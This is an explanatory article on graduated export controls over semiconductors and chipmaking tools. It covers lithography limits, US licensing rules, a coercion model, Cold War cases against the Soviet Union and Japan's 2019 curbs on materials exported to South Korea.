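# Graduated export restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

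## What lies between open trade and a total ban

Graduated export restrictions are limits on trade that a government tightens or loosens in steps, often in response to another government's behaviour. In the semiconductor industry, they can cover advanced chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the repairs and updates that keep those machines running. The industry is suited to this kind of pressure because a few suppliers in a few countries make products that nobody else can. Short of a complete ban, a government can require licences, attach conditions to them, close laboratories to foreign researchers, withhold intellectual property, or require official permission to maintain a machine. The United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands have all used such measures, and the European Union adopted a law in 2023 that would let it do the same.

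Different restrictions on the same machine can have very different effects. A lithography scanner prints the pattern of a chip onto silicon, and the most advanced scanners come from one Dutch company, ASML. If a government blocks ASML from selling a scanner to a foreign factory, the factory keeps making what it made before and loses only the growth it had planned. If the government allows the sale but some years later forbids ASML to repair the scanner, the factory loses current production from a machine it has already paid for. A repair ban is also easier to lift than a sales ban, at least early on, since an engineer can be back on site within days.

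### How a chip is made, and why the machines need their makers

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's circuits and check that they will work. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the material underneath, adds new material and repeats the steps for the next layer. The whole process can take up to two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law. One wafer can hold hundreds of chips, which the manufacturer cuts apart, tests and packages.

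Lithography is the projection step. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. The finest line it can print follows from a short formula, which ASML gives as:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25.

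Export policy mostly concerns two kinds of scanner. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water between lens and wafer, and the best models reach a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. An EUV scanner, which only ASML makes, uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and mirrors with an aperture of up to 0.55. At the physical limit, the resolution formula gives a smallest feature size of about 36 nanometres for DUV and 6 for EUV.

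A fab without EUV can get below 36 nanometres by multi-patterning. It prints and etches every second line of the pattern, then prints the missing lines in the gaps with another mask. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished pattern is twice as dense. *Deep UV Photolithography*, a guide from MKS, an American supplier of chipmaking components, lists this among the methods that carried 193-nanometre light past its ordinary limit of about 65 nanometres. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has pushed this light further. Matthew Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* cites an analysis by the firm TechInsights of a 2022 chip that SMIC made without EUV. The chip belongs to the 7-nanometre generation, a label that does not measure any one line.

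Multi-patterning exposes the same layer several times, and each pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. A fab that relies on it uses its scanners more heavily and needs them better calibrated than a fab that prints the layer in one exposure. Restrictions on servicing DUV machines therefore affect advanced chips too, even though the machines belong to an older generation.

Chipmaking machines are demanding to maintain. ASML says that its machines draw on a supply chain of over a hundred thousand components, often from sole suppliers. To make the light in an EUV scanner, laser pulses flatten and then vaporise falling droplets of tin, 50,000 times a second according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Parts wear out, alignment drifts, and diagnosing a fault takes the maker's own software and people. For export control, servicing includes engineers, spare parts, calibration, diagnostics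 and software updates. ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales from service and upgrades to installed machines, a quarter of the total across all its customers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the year's growth in that income at 26.2 percent and attributes it to more machines in use, heavier use by some customers and more EUV upgrades.

### How a licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send goods, software, technology or services abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for civilian items and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* requires it to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent checking the buyer or seeking assurances from the buyer's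 government. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application and recommend conditions, and disagreements among them can go through three interagency bodies to the president. If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider.

A licence for goods caps their quantity and value, and normally lasts four years. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and may order a shipment already on its way to turn back. Buyers who depend on licences, which can take months to obtain, therefore risk losing access within a day even if every application is approved.

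How BIS treats an application depends on the licensing policy for the item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless there is a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows special reasons. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither. BIS applies all three policies to one group of items that includes quantum computing equipment and the technology for the newest transistor design. It presumes approval for close allies and denial for China and other countries of concern, and reviews applications for everyone else case by case. Moving an item from one policy to another is a graduated step because it changes the odds of getting a licence but keeps the licence requirement in place. In January 2026, BIS moved certain AI chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review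 for applicants who meet set conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

Licence requirements can also depend on the recipient. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled exports without a licence. BIS's *Entity List* dates the list's first publication to February 1997, when the concern was that exports would be diverted to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each listing can have its own licence requirement and review policy, as BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* sets out, so officials can restrict one company more severely than a competitor in the same city.

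The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export licensing to some goods made in other countries. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains a version for advanced chipmaking equipment, which applies if the seller knows that a machine is going to China or another listed destination and the machine meets one of three conditions. It must be a direct product of specified US technology or software, come from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology, or contain a chip from such a factory. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies conclude in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that the chip condition covers effectively every chip on earth. The United States exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls, so the Dutch government can license ASML's parts, software and servicing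 itself.

Export restrictions can also apply inside a country's borders. When a company or university in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, US law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status. The rules also don't cover research intended for open publication or the contents of published patents. A government that closes research access can therefore withhold mostly unpublished know-how. If it restricts intellectual property, it can withhold the legal right to use a design, along with the files and advice that make the design usable.

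The last category is controls on technical assistance, which matter most for servicing. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires an American person or firm to get a licence to install, maintain or repair equipment at a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment itself is outside US control. Applications usually face a presumption of denial, but they are reviewed case by case where, for example, an uncontrolled item would do the same job. The rule leaves a sizeable gap because it exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in allied countries. It therefore doesn't stop an American engineer employed by a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker from servicing the equipment.

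BIS extended these assistance controls to advanced chipmaking in October 2022, and the first effects came quickly. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* reports that numerous American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent that November. That drop followed a package of new rules, so it does not show the effect of the assistance controls alone.

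### The measures side by side

The ratings below are expectations that follow from how each measure works. "Full denial" means refusing new sales, parts, software and servicing together.

| Measure | Speed of effect | Reversibility | Cost to the sender | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Delay at once; shortage only if refusals follow | High: officials can simply approve | Low at first, rising as buyers look elsewhere | Varies with the item; buyers can stockpile |
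| Conditions on a licence | Slow | High: officials can rewrite the terms | Low, since sales continue | Little need for it; quiet evasion is easier |
| Research access | Years | Partial: people who leave may not return | Lost talent and joint work | Moderate: published science stays open |
| Intellectual property | Slow for existing products, faster for new designs | High on paper, lower once the target redesigns | Lost royalties | Moderate: other designs, or use without permission |
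| Software updates | Days to months; old versions often keep running | High | Moderate, mostly in trust | Hard for machine-control software |
| Parts and servicing | Weeks to months, as stocks of parts run down | High early, lower as the target strips machines for parts | High: steady income and reputation | Hard at first, easier for older machines |
| Full denial | At once for new capacity, later for existing machines | Low once customers have left | Highest | Hardest, with the strongest motive to try |

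The damage to suppliers' reputations from cutting off servicing matters more than the lost service revenue suggests. A customer who buys a machine that will run for decades also relies on the supplier's promise to support it. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, quotes a 1983 report by a US House committee which found that export controls had convinced buyers around the world not to rely on American firms, especially for projects needing "long-term servicing, spare parts, and the like". The committee added that foreign competitors had exploited this. The same worry recurs in the current American dispute over the MATCH Act and a servicing ban.

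### Coercion and denial

A government may restrict exports to coerce another country, lifting the restriction if that country changes its conduct, or to deny it a technology whatever it does. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, described a policy of denial in September 2022 when he said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Because the aim is the lead itself, no concession by Beijing could satisfy it.

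Casey, writing for the Congressional Research Service, identifies three practical purposes of US export controls: to keep goods from a foreign party, to keep Americans from supplying them, and to signal disapproval. A government can pursue any of these without telling the target how to get the controls lifted. Coercion requires more, because the target has to know what the sender wants and believe that complying will bring relief.

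Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a military threat works only alongside an assurance, because the target needs a choice. "Stop, or we cut off your spare parts" must also imply "and if you stop, we will not". If the target expects to lose the parts anyway, conceding means giving something up for nothing. The target therefore has good reason to doubt an offer to lift a restriction in return for better conduct if officials also say that the restriction protects a technological lead. The government can reduce this doubt by lifting part of the restriction before it asks for the next concession, or by writing an expiry date into the rule, but it cannot easily bind its successors.

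### When a target gives way

The target should yield if the expected cost of continued restriction, shrinking as substitutes arrive, exceeds the value of what it must give up. Let L be the loss in the first year, s the share of the loss that survives each further year of finding substitutes, and d the weight the target puts on next year relative to this one. The total cost of holding out is

C = L / (1 − d × s)

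and the target yields if C is greater than V, the value of the concession.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a restriction costs the target $10 billion in its first year, the target values the concession at $25 billion, and d is 0.95. If a substitute halves the remaining loss each year, s is 0.5 and holding out costs about $19 billion, so the target refuses. If the substitute removes only a fifth of the remaining loss each year, s is 0.8 and holding out costs about $42 billion, so the target gives way even though its first-year loss is the same.

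The calculation assumes that the restriction ends when the target complies. Let q be the probability the target assigns to that. A target that concedes still faces the cost C with probability 1 − q, so it yields only if q × C is greater than V. In the slow case, q must be above 0.6. A target that sees at most a 50% chance of relief therefore holds out, even though it would yield if it trusted the promise of relief. If q is zero, no cost is high enough to make the target yield, and the restriction can only deny it the technology.

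Albert Hirschman worked out much of this reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study prompted in part by Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. He argued that the power to interrupt trade gives a state influence over its partners. The amount of influence depends on what the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful it would be to adjust without it. These factors are close to L and s. He added that the partner's own exporters and importers, whose livelihoods depend on the trade, will press their government to keep it going. In the formula, their lobbying would lower V because it makes refusal politically harder.

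Hirschman mostly considered pairs of trading countries. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), look at networks. Global finance and communications have grown around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. They call the power to shut others out the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint in chipmaking is a product or service with so few suppliers that they can deny it to everyone else, which means that s is close to one. Farrell and Newman also stress that a state gains little from a hub on its territory unless it has the institutions to exploit it. The United States is unusual in this respect. Allen and Goldston find that US allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, although most can put some controls on advanced chips and equipment.

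Neither theory specifies how long a chokepoint lasts once a government starts to use it. The value of s depends partly on how much the target chooses to spend on replacements. One study that Casey cites, of India's space programme under export controls, concluded that a target willing to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually reach a basic level of capability. That timescale gives a coercive threat years to work, but it also limits how long a policy of denial can remain effective.

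Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants to slow China's progress toward making its own chipmaking tools. His chapter in *Silicon Triangle*, a 2023 volume from the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society on chips, Taiwan and China, sets out a "jet-engine strategy" of controlling the tools and their subsystems while leaving most finished chips unrestricted. China's toolmakers buy power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place from suppliers in the United States, Japan and Europe. NAURA, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021 and was growing at 53 percent a year. Withholding the subsystems would keep Chinese fabs dependent on foreign machines, so China would continue to fear a wartime cut-off. Pottinger compares the aim to letting China buy oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC. He would extend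 controls to equipment for older 28-nanometre chips, and he suggests a "soft ban" in which ASML moves customers outside China to the front of its waiting list for DUV scanners.

Pottinger acknowledges that export controls "tend to delay, rather than deny", and according to the chapter's introduction, the strategy could hurt US and allied firms and even slow the industry's progress worldwide. A harder problem is that his title uses the word "deterring", but he names no conduct that would end the restrictions. Beijing could leave Taiwan in peace for decades and still be unable to buy the subsystems, so in this respect the restrictions are a policy of denial. The deterrent is the threat of a larger cut-off in a war. If controls imposed now slow China's toolmakers, s stays high and that threat remains strong. But governments cannot threaten to cut off supplies they have already cut off, and each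 cut gives China more reason to build its own. Beijing had reason enough before the controls, since its 2014 plan, by Pottinger's account, aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025.

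## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1978 to 1982

Between 1978 and 1982, the United States used export licences to pressure the Soviet Union, withholding them after Soviet actions it objected to and later restoring some. President Carter blocked a computer for a news agency and held up parts for a truck factory, and President Reagan tried to obstruct a gas pipeline. None of this equipment was as scarce as a lithography scanner. Moscow could usually find another supplier in Western Europe or Japan, so the results depended heavily on whether America's allies cooperated.

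### CoCom and its exceptions

Western governments already coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It dated from 1949, and by 1982 its members were the United States, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain. It rested on an informal understanding because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies that members would not sell to the bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a *Texas National Security Review* article on CoCom's record (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), finds that members wanted to disrupt ordinary trade as little as possible.

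A government that wanted to sell something on the list could ask the committee for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. When relations between the superpowers eased in the 1970s, members made thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the committee altogether.

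The United States could easily tighten controls by no longer asking CoCom for exceptions. But CoCom's lists covered only goods with military uses. To punish the Soviet Union by withholding drilling equipment, the United States had to act under American law and hope that foreign competitors would not sell it instead.

### Huntington's case for conditional trade

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had worked for Carter's National Security Council, wanted to make ordinary trade depend on Soviet conduct. Huntington, Holzman and colleagues (1978) debated the idea in *Trade, Technology, and Leverage*, published in the journal *Foreign Policy*. Huntington reasoned that the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic weapons and that détente had given way to a new phase of the relationship after about 1973, but that the United States was still far ahead economically. It should use this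 advantage, he argued, by allowing more trade when Moscow cooperated and less when it did not. Council officials called the approach "conditioned flexibility". In practice, it meant controlling goods that CoCom let its members sell, such as oil exploration equipment and common computer products.

In their reply, "The Limits of Pressure", the economists Franklyn Holzman and Richard Portes doubted that Washington had much leverage. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department, was more concerned with security. He estimated that controls on Soviet access to electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. If he was right, relaxing those controls as a reward for good behaviour would give away part of that lead. Companies complained that what they called "light switch" diplomacy kept them from signing long contracts, because the government might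 cancel the contracts after the next crisis.

These disagreements were partly about what the controls were for. *Strategies of Economic Containment* (Mastanduno, 1985) distinguishes economic warfare, which tries to weaken the target's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds only what would strengthen its armed forces. Its example is basic integrated circuits, which the CIA believed the Soviet Union could make in large enough numbers for its military but not for its whole economy. A strategic embargo would therefore allow their sale, while economic warfare would forbid it. Even a strategic embargo would block the know-how for making the circuits if the Soviets could use it to produce more advanced ones for weapons.

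Huntington favoured linkage, which makes trade depend on what the target does. This makes it a form of coercion, while strategic embargo and economic warfare are forms of denial. CoCom's members had agreed to a strategic embargo, but over the next four years Washington repeatedly asked them to support linkage, and some of its aims in the pipeline dispute amounted to economic warfare.

### The dissident trials, 1978

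In July 1978, a Moscow court convicted Anatoly Shcharansky, a Jewish computer programmer and human rights activist, of treason. Time's *The Shcharansky Trial* reported a sentence of 13 years in prison and a labour camp. Carter responded by cancelling the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to TASS, the official Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. He also required a licence for every export of oil technology to the Soviet Union. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* described the licensing rule as a warning that he might next stop Dresser Industries, a Texas company, from selling the Soviets a $144 million plant.

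The computer had some military relevance. An industry insider quoted in a press report from the time, *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, said that officials worried about its use for military command and control. The Dresser plant was to make drill bits for oil wells, and the main argument for stopping it was leverage. A year earlier, the CIA had forecast that Soviet oil production would soon peak and then fall sharply by the mid-1980s. Supporters of linkage concluded that Moscow would find it hard to do without American drilling equipment.

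The warning was weak from the start. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* that the administration was expected to let the Dresser deal go ahead. Moscow therefore had little reason to think it would lose more than one computer through defiance. Shcharansky stayed in prison until a prisoner exchange in 1986, and the predicted collapse in oil production did not happen.

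Some American companies suffered lasting losses. Before 1978, Caterpillar had 85 percent of the Soviet market for pipelaying machines, and Komatsu of Japan had the other 15 percent. By 1983, after further rounds of controls, Caterpillar said that the shares had reversed. Komatsu had expanded its capacity to meet the demand, and in March 1983 it announced an order from Moscow for 500 machines worth $210 million. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a review of the period by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gives the market-share figures.

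### Afghanistan and the Kama River plant

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led to much broader restrictions. In early January 1980, the Carter administration suspended all individual licences for exports to the Soviet Union and stopped processing new applications. Exporters returned more than 1,000 licences. Over half had expired or covered goods already on their way, and a review of the rest reinstated 281 and revoked 120. When licensing resumed that spring, the United States stopped requesting most CoCom exceptions and persuaded the other members to do the same. It reviewed applications to export technology for manufacturing oil and gas equipment with a presumption of denial, but applications to export the finished equipment with a presumption of approval.

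Carter also cut planned grain sales from 25 million tonnes to 8 million. The Soviet Union replaced about half the missing American grain in the first half of 1980 and almost all of it in the second. Supporting American farmers cost the US government a little over $2 billion. Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it in April 1981, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Because the Soviet Union had conceded nothing, its leaders could reasonably conclude that pressure from American farmers would end an embargo sooner than a change in Soviet behaviour would.

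The Kama River truck plant is the closest parallel to a modern dispute over servicing, because the Soviets had already installed Western machines there. The plant, the largest of its kind in the world, had bought nearly $1.3 billion of Western equipment, engineering help and know-how, about $500 million of it from American firms. An IBM 370 computer controlled its foundries. *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations* (Farnsworth, 1980), published in the *New York Times* on 4 January 1980, reported that trucks from the plant had turned up with Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Officials were considering revoking two licences for spare parts for the plant's computers. The commerce secretary found that the Soviets had broken no rules, because the original licences had put no conditions on how they used the trucks.

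The suspension of licences stopped shipments of the computer parts to the Kama River truck plant, and new controls kept Ingersoll-Rand, an American manufacturer, from delivering an $8 million engine assembly line. In 1981, the United States halted all shipments of new equipment and spare parts to the plant. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) found that the restrictions had caused short-term disruption and delayed some production, but that the Soviets had generally obtained what they needed elsewhere. They readily found parts for the IBM computer and spares for the foundry's blasting machines in Western Europe, and Fiat of Italy supplied a replacement engine line. Managers also took parts from imported computers that they had never used.

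The Reagan administration had told Congress that blocking the engine line "greatly delayed" the expansion of engine production. With several more years of evidence, the CIA estimated that the plant made about 105,000 trucks in 1984 and would reach its planned 150,000 around 1990, years late. But it attributed the delay mostly to slow construction, unreliable Soviet suppliers and badly trained workers. Deliveries to the Soviet military rose steeply from 1982, while the embargo was in force.

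Ingersoll-Rand's insurance covered only part of its losses. Insurers would not cover further sales of automotive equipment to the Soviet bloc, so the company gave up on $60 million of possible business, and several hundred workers and contractors lost their jobs.

Yet the plant depended on foreign servicing. The CIA noted that the plant's machines needed repeated visits from Western engineers, and that managers had trouble getting parts for some of them even before the embargo. The United States failed to exploit this dependence because engineers and parts were available from several countries, so s in the formula given earlier was low. A similar ban would have been far more damaging if a single company had made the machines and its government had joined the embargo.

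### The pipeline

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and suspended all licensing of exports to it. On 29 December, he extended the licence requirement for oil and gas equipment to include equipment for refining and pipelines. With no licences available, this amounted to an embargo. His administration had already been trying to talk Western Europe out of a new pipeline from Siberia, which would supply gas to West Germany, France, Italy and other countries. Moscow was building it largely with European loans and equipment.

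The United States could not stop the project just by withholding its own products. It didn't make the wide steel pipe that was the largest Soviet import for such projects, but it did have turbine technology. The pipeline's compressor stations used 25-megawatt turbines, and firms in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had contracts to supply these turbines with General Electric rotors and blades. The December rules barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from selling the Soviets anything that contained American parts or materials, or that they had made with American technology received after August 1978.

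On 22 June 1982, the administration extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms, forbidding them to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union even if the equipment contained nothing American. This included European manufacturers using General Electric designs under licence. The rules also applied to contracts that companies had already signed and exports that the US government had already licensed.

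Foreign ministers of the European Economic Community declared within four days that the controls violated international law. European governments also wanted the pipeline because it would reduce their dependence on oil from OPEC, and the contracts meant work for their factories during a recession. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Many European officials also saw trade with Moscow as a source of stability and doubted that sanctions would achieve anything in Poland. They considered the policy hypocritical because Reagan had lifted the embargo on grain, the one product in which America dominated the Soviet market, and was now asking Europe to give up its own sales.

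The French government formally ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and the British government did the same. Italy announced that its contracts would stand. On 26 August, Dresser's French subsidiary shipped three compressors. The US Commerce Department immediately cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a French state-owned company, from all American goods, services and technology. It later imposed narrower bans, limited to oil and gas, on firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany, and reduced the ban on Dresser France to the same scope.

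The administration was no clearer with Moscow about the purpose of the pipeline sanctions. OTA counted five justifications: protesting martial law, preventing European dependence on Soviet gas, slowing Soviet economic development, protesting the alleged use of slave labour on the pipeline, and denying Moscow hard currency. Linkage could work if the sanctions were a protest over martial law, since Moscow could in principle help to end martial law. But if the aim was to keep Soviet gas out of Europe, a settlement in Poland would give Washington no reason to lift them. Soviet leaders who wanted the sanctions lifted could not tell which demands they had to meet.

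Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, while Poland was still under martial law. In return, the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union, including one by CoCom on whether to control oil and gas equipment. Even in Washington, informed observers disagreed about what the studies would cover. The agreement let the administration end a dispute it was not winning with its allies, and the Soviet Union did not have to offer anything. The Commerce Department estimated that the controls on American exports would have cost US firms $300 million to $600 million over three years. Keeping the June extension might have cost their foreign subsidiaries and licensees another $1.6 billion.

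In 1983 there was still no agreement on whether the sanctions had delayed the pipeline. OTA thought American embargoes had probably hurt the Soviet Union, but not enough to make a real economic difference. It worried more about business between the United States and its allies, which was worth many times as much as American trade with the Soviet Union. Any company choosing between American and Japanese technology now had to consider that the US government might later forbid it to export products made with the American technology.

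### What CoCom's record suggests about China

Lind and Mastanduno use this history to argue that American controls on China will weaken with time. They expect the list of restricted goods to keep growing, as CoCom's did, because officials find it hard to separate civilian from military technology and politicians gain by demanding tougher rules. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. One breach can also encourage another. Toshiba, for example, had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The machines helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers.

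Lind and Mastanduno present strong evidence that CoCom leaked. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno attribute much of the remaining gap to central planning, which left Soviet factories bad at using what their spies obtained. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, so each leak should help them more. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. That is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have advanced with unrestricted access. It is also hard to reconcile with an expert's estimate in their article that a Chinese firm might need three times as many of the chips it could buy to match an American firm.

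The comparison is less discouraging for chipmaking machines than for chips. Chips are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox, but a scanner needs servicing that smugglers cannot supply. The Soviet Union could replace an American engine line with an Italian one, while a Chinese fab that loses ASML would find few alternatives. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that the United States and its closest allies hold most of the key technology, but they worry about whether the allies will keep withholding it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the whole Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China can also retaliate by restricting minerals that the allies' industries need.

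CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, and nothing comparable exists today. When the United States announced its chip controls before its partners announced theirs, Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile DUV scanners and other equipment. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom, even though the stockpiling seems like a good argument for one. They think a formal body would force governments to choose openly between the United States and China, and that some, perhaps including South Korea, would refuse to join. The United States would then be tempted to coerce them with extraterritorial rules, as it did in 1982 and now threatens to do again with its claims over allied chipmaking equipment.

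## Licence requirements used in political disputes by Japan and Taiwan

In July 2019, Japan changed the licensing rules for three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and screens, but did not ban their export. The two governments, both US allies, were arguing over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War. In September 2025, Taiwan announced a similar requirement for chips going to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan's representative office out of its capital, but withdrew the announcement two days later. Both cases bear on whether a government can exert pressure just by requiring exporters to ask permission, even if it usually grants it.

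### Japan's new rules

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a scanner prints a circuit pattern. Hydrogen fluoride, as a gas or a liquid, etches away unwanted material and cleans impurities off the wafer. Fluorinated polyimide is a plastic used in flexible displays.

Japanese exporters had been able to send all three materials to South Korea under bulk licences, which cover repeated shipments for up to three years. From 4 July 2019 they needed individual licences. They also had to apply to the head office of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) instead of a local bureau, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019). For each contract, an exporter had to report the material's specifications and who would use it, according to Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*. The standard review period was 90 days, and an individual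 licence lasted six months.

The rules were narrower than the headlines implied. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019), a defence of the policy by a Japanese non-governmental centre on export controls, explains that they covered photoresist only for EUV scanners and polyimide only for a few new uses. Korean factories could still buy photoresist without a licence for chips then in mass production. Hydrogen fluoride had no such exemption, partly because it is also used to make the nerve agent sarin.

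On 2 August, Japan decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, and the change took effect on 28 August, according to EY (2019). Exporters to South Korea lost the easiest type of bulk licence, though they could still apply for stricter types. METI also gained the power to require a licence for almost any product it suspected would be used in weapons. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, counted 4,898 items covered by this "catch-all" power. For 707 of them, South Korea got more than half its imports from Japan, and for 82 it got all its imports from Japan. Japan had not used the power against South Korea by early 2020, but Korean companies had no assurance that it wouldn't.

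### Security or retaliation

In 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered several Japanese companies to compensate victims of forced labour. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. When METI announced the new rules, it said that "relations of trust" between the countries had been "significantly harmed", according to BSS, the Bangladeshi news agency. South Korea concluded that Japan was retaliating for the court rulings.

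Japan denied this. It said it had found "inappropriate incidents" in the handling of Japanese goods, that Seoul had refused to discuss them, and that it was only ending special treatment. METI would not describe the incidents, but CISTEC suggested some likely ones. South Korean authorities had detected 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods since 2015, nearly half of them related to chemical or biological weapons. Korean chipmakers had also sent about 4,000 tons of hydrogen fluoride to their own factories in China in 2018, although exporters in Japan had obtained licences for its use in South Korea.

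The timing strongly suggests that the court rulings played a part. But Japan's denial limited what it could get from the restrictions. It had said that the licence requirements had nothing to do with forced labour, so it could not publicly promise to relax them in return for a settlement. The only condition it could state was that South Korea improve its export controls.

### What happened to the trade

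On 8 August, five weeks after the change, METI announced the first individual licence, which was for photoresist. At the end of August, it approved a shipment of hydrogen fluoride gas, reportedly for Samsung, on an application made around 4 July, according to The Japan Times (2019). Nobody applied to export polyimide until mid-September, according to CISTEC, and that licence took about 15 days. METI did not license liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November.

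*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) compares the value of South Korea's monthly imports from Japan with the average for the 18 months before the change, which equals 100 in the table.

| Material | July 2019 | July to December 2019 | July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of Korean imports, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192 | 99 | 110 | 94%, then 94% |
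| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 85 | 83 | 45%, then 40% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 8 | 12 | 43%, then 11% |

To isolate the effect of the licences, Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each material to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of similar products. Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were 96.8 percent lower in the third quarter of 2019 than expected from these comparisons, and they were still depressed in 2021. They found no clear effect on the other two materials.

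That doesn't rule out a shortage of EUV photoresist. Customs officials count it together with ordinary photoresist, and it makes up less than 1 percent of the category by quantity. Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium are better evidence. Makioka and Zhang estimate that their value rose more than ninefold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. This fits a switch to EUV photoresist, which costs thousands of dollars a kilogram. Samsung bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian company partly owned by JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker. Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so Kim reasonably treats the Belgian sales as Japanese supply rerouted through Belgium.

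No production line is known to have stopped. South Korea's trade ministry said in October 2019 that it had no reports of actual damage to production, and a year after the change The Asia Business Daily's *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported* reached the same conclusion. Makioka and Zhang did find a steep, brief fall in South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany. They suggest that companies postponed buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. But this evidence is thin, because the market for memory chips was weak that year and a few large machines can swing a quarter's figures.

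### Delay and the fear of refusal

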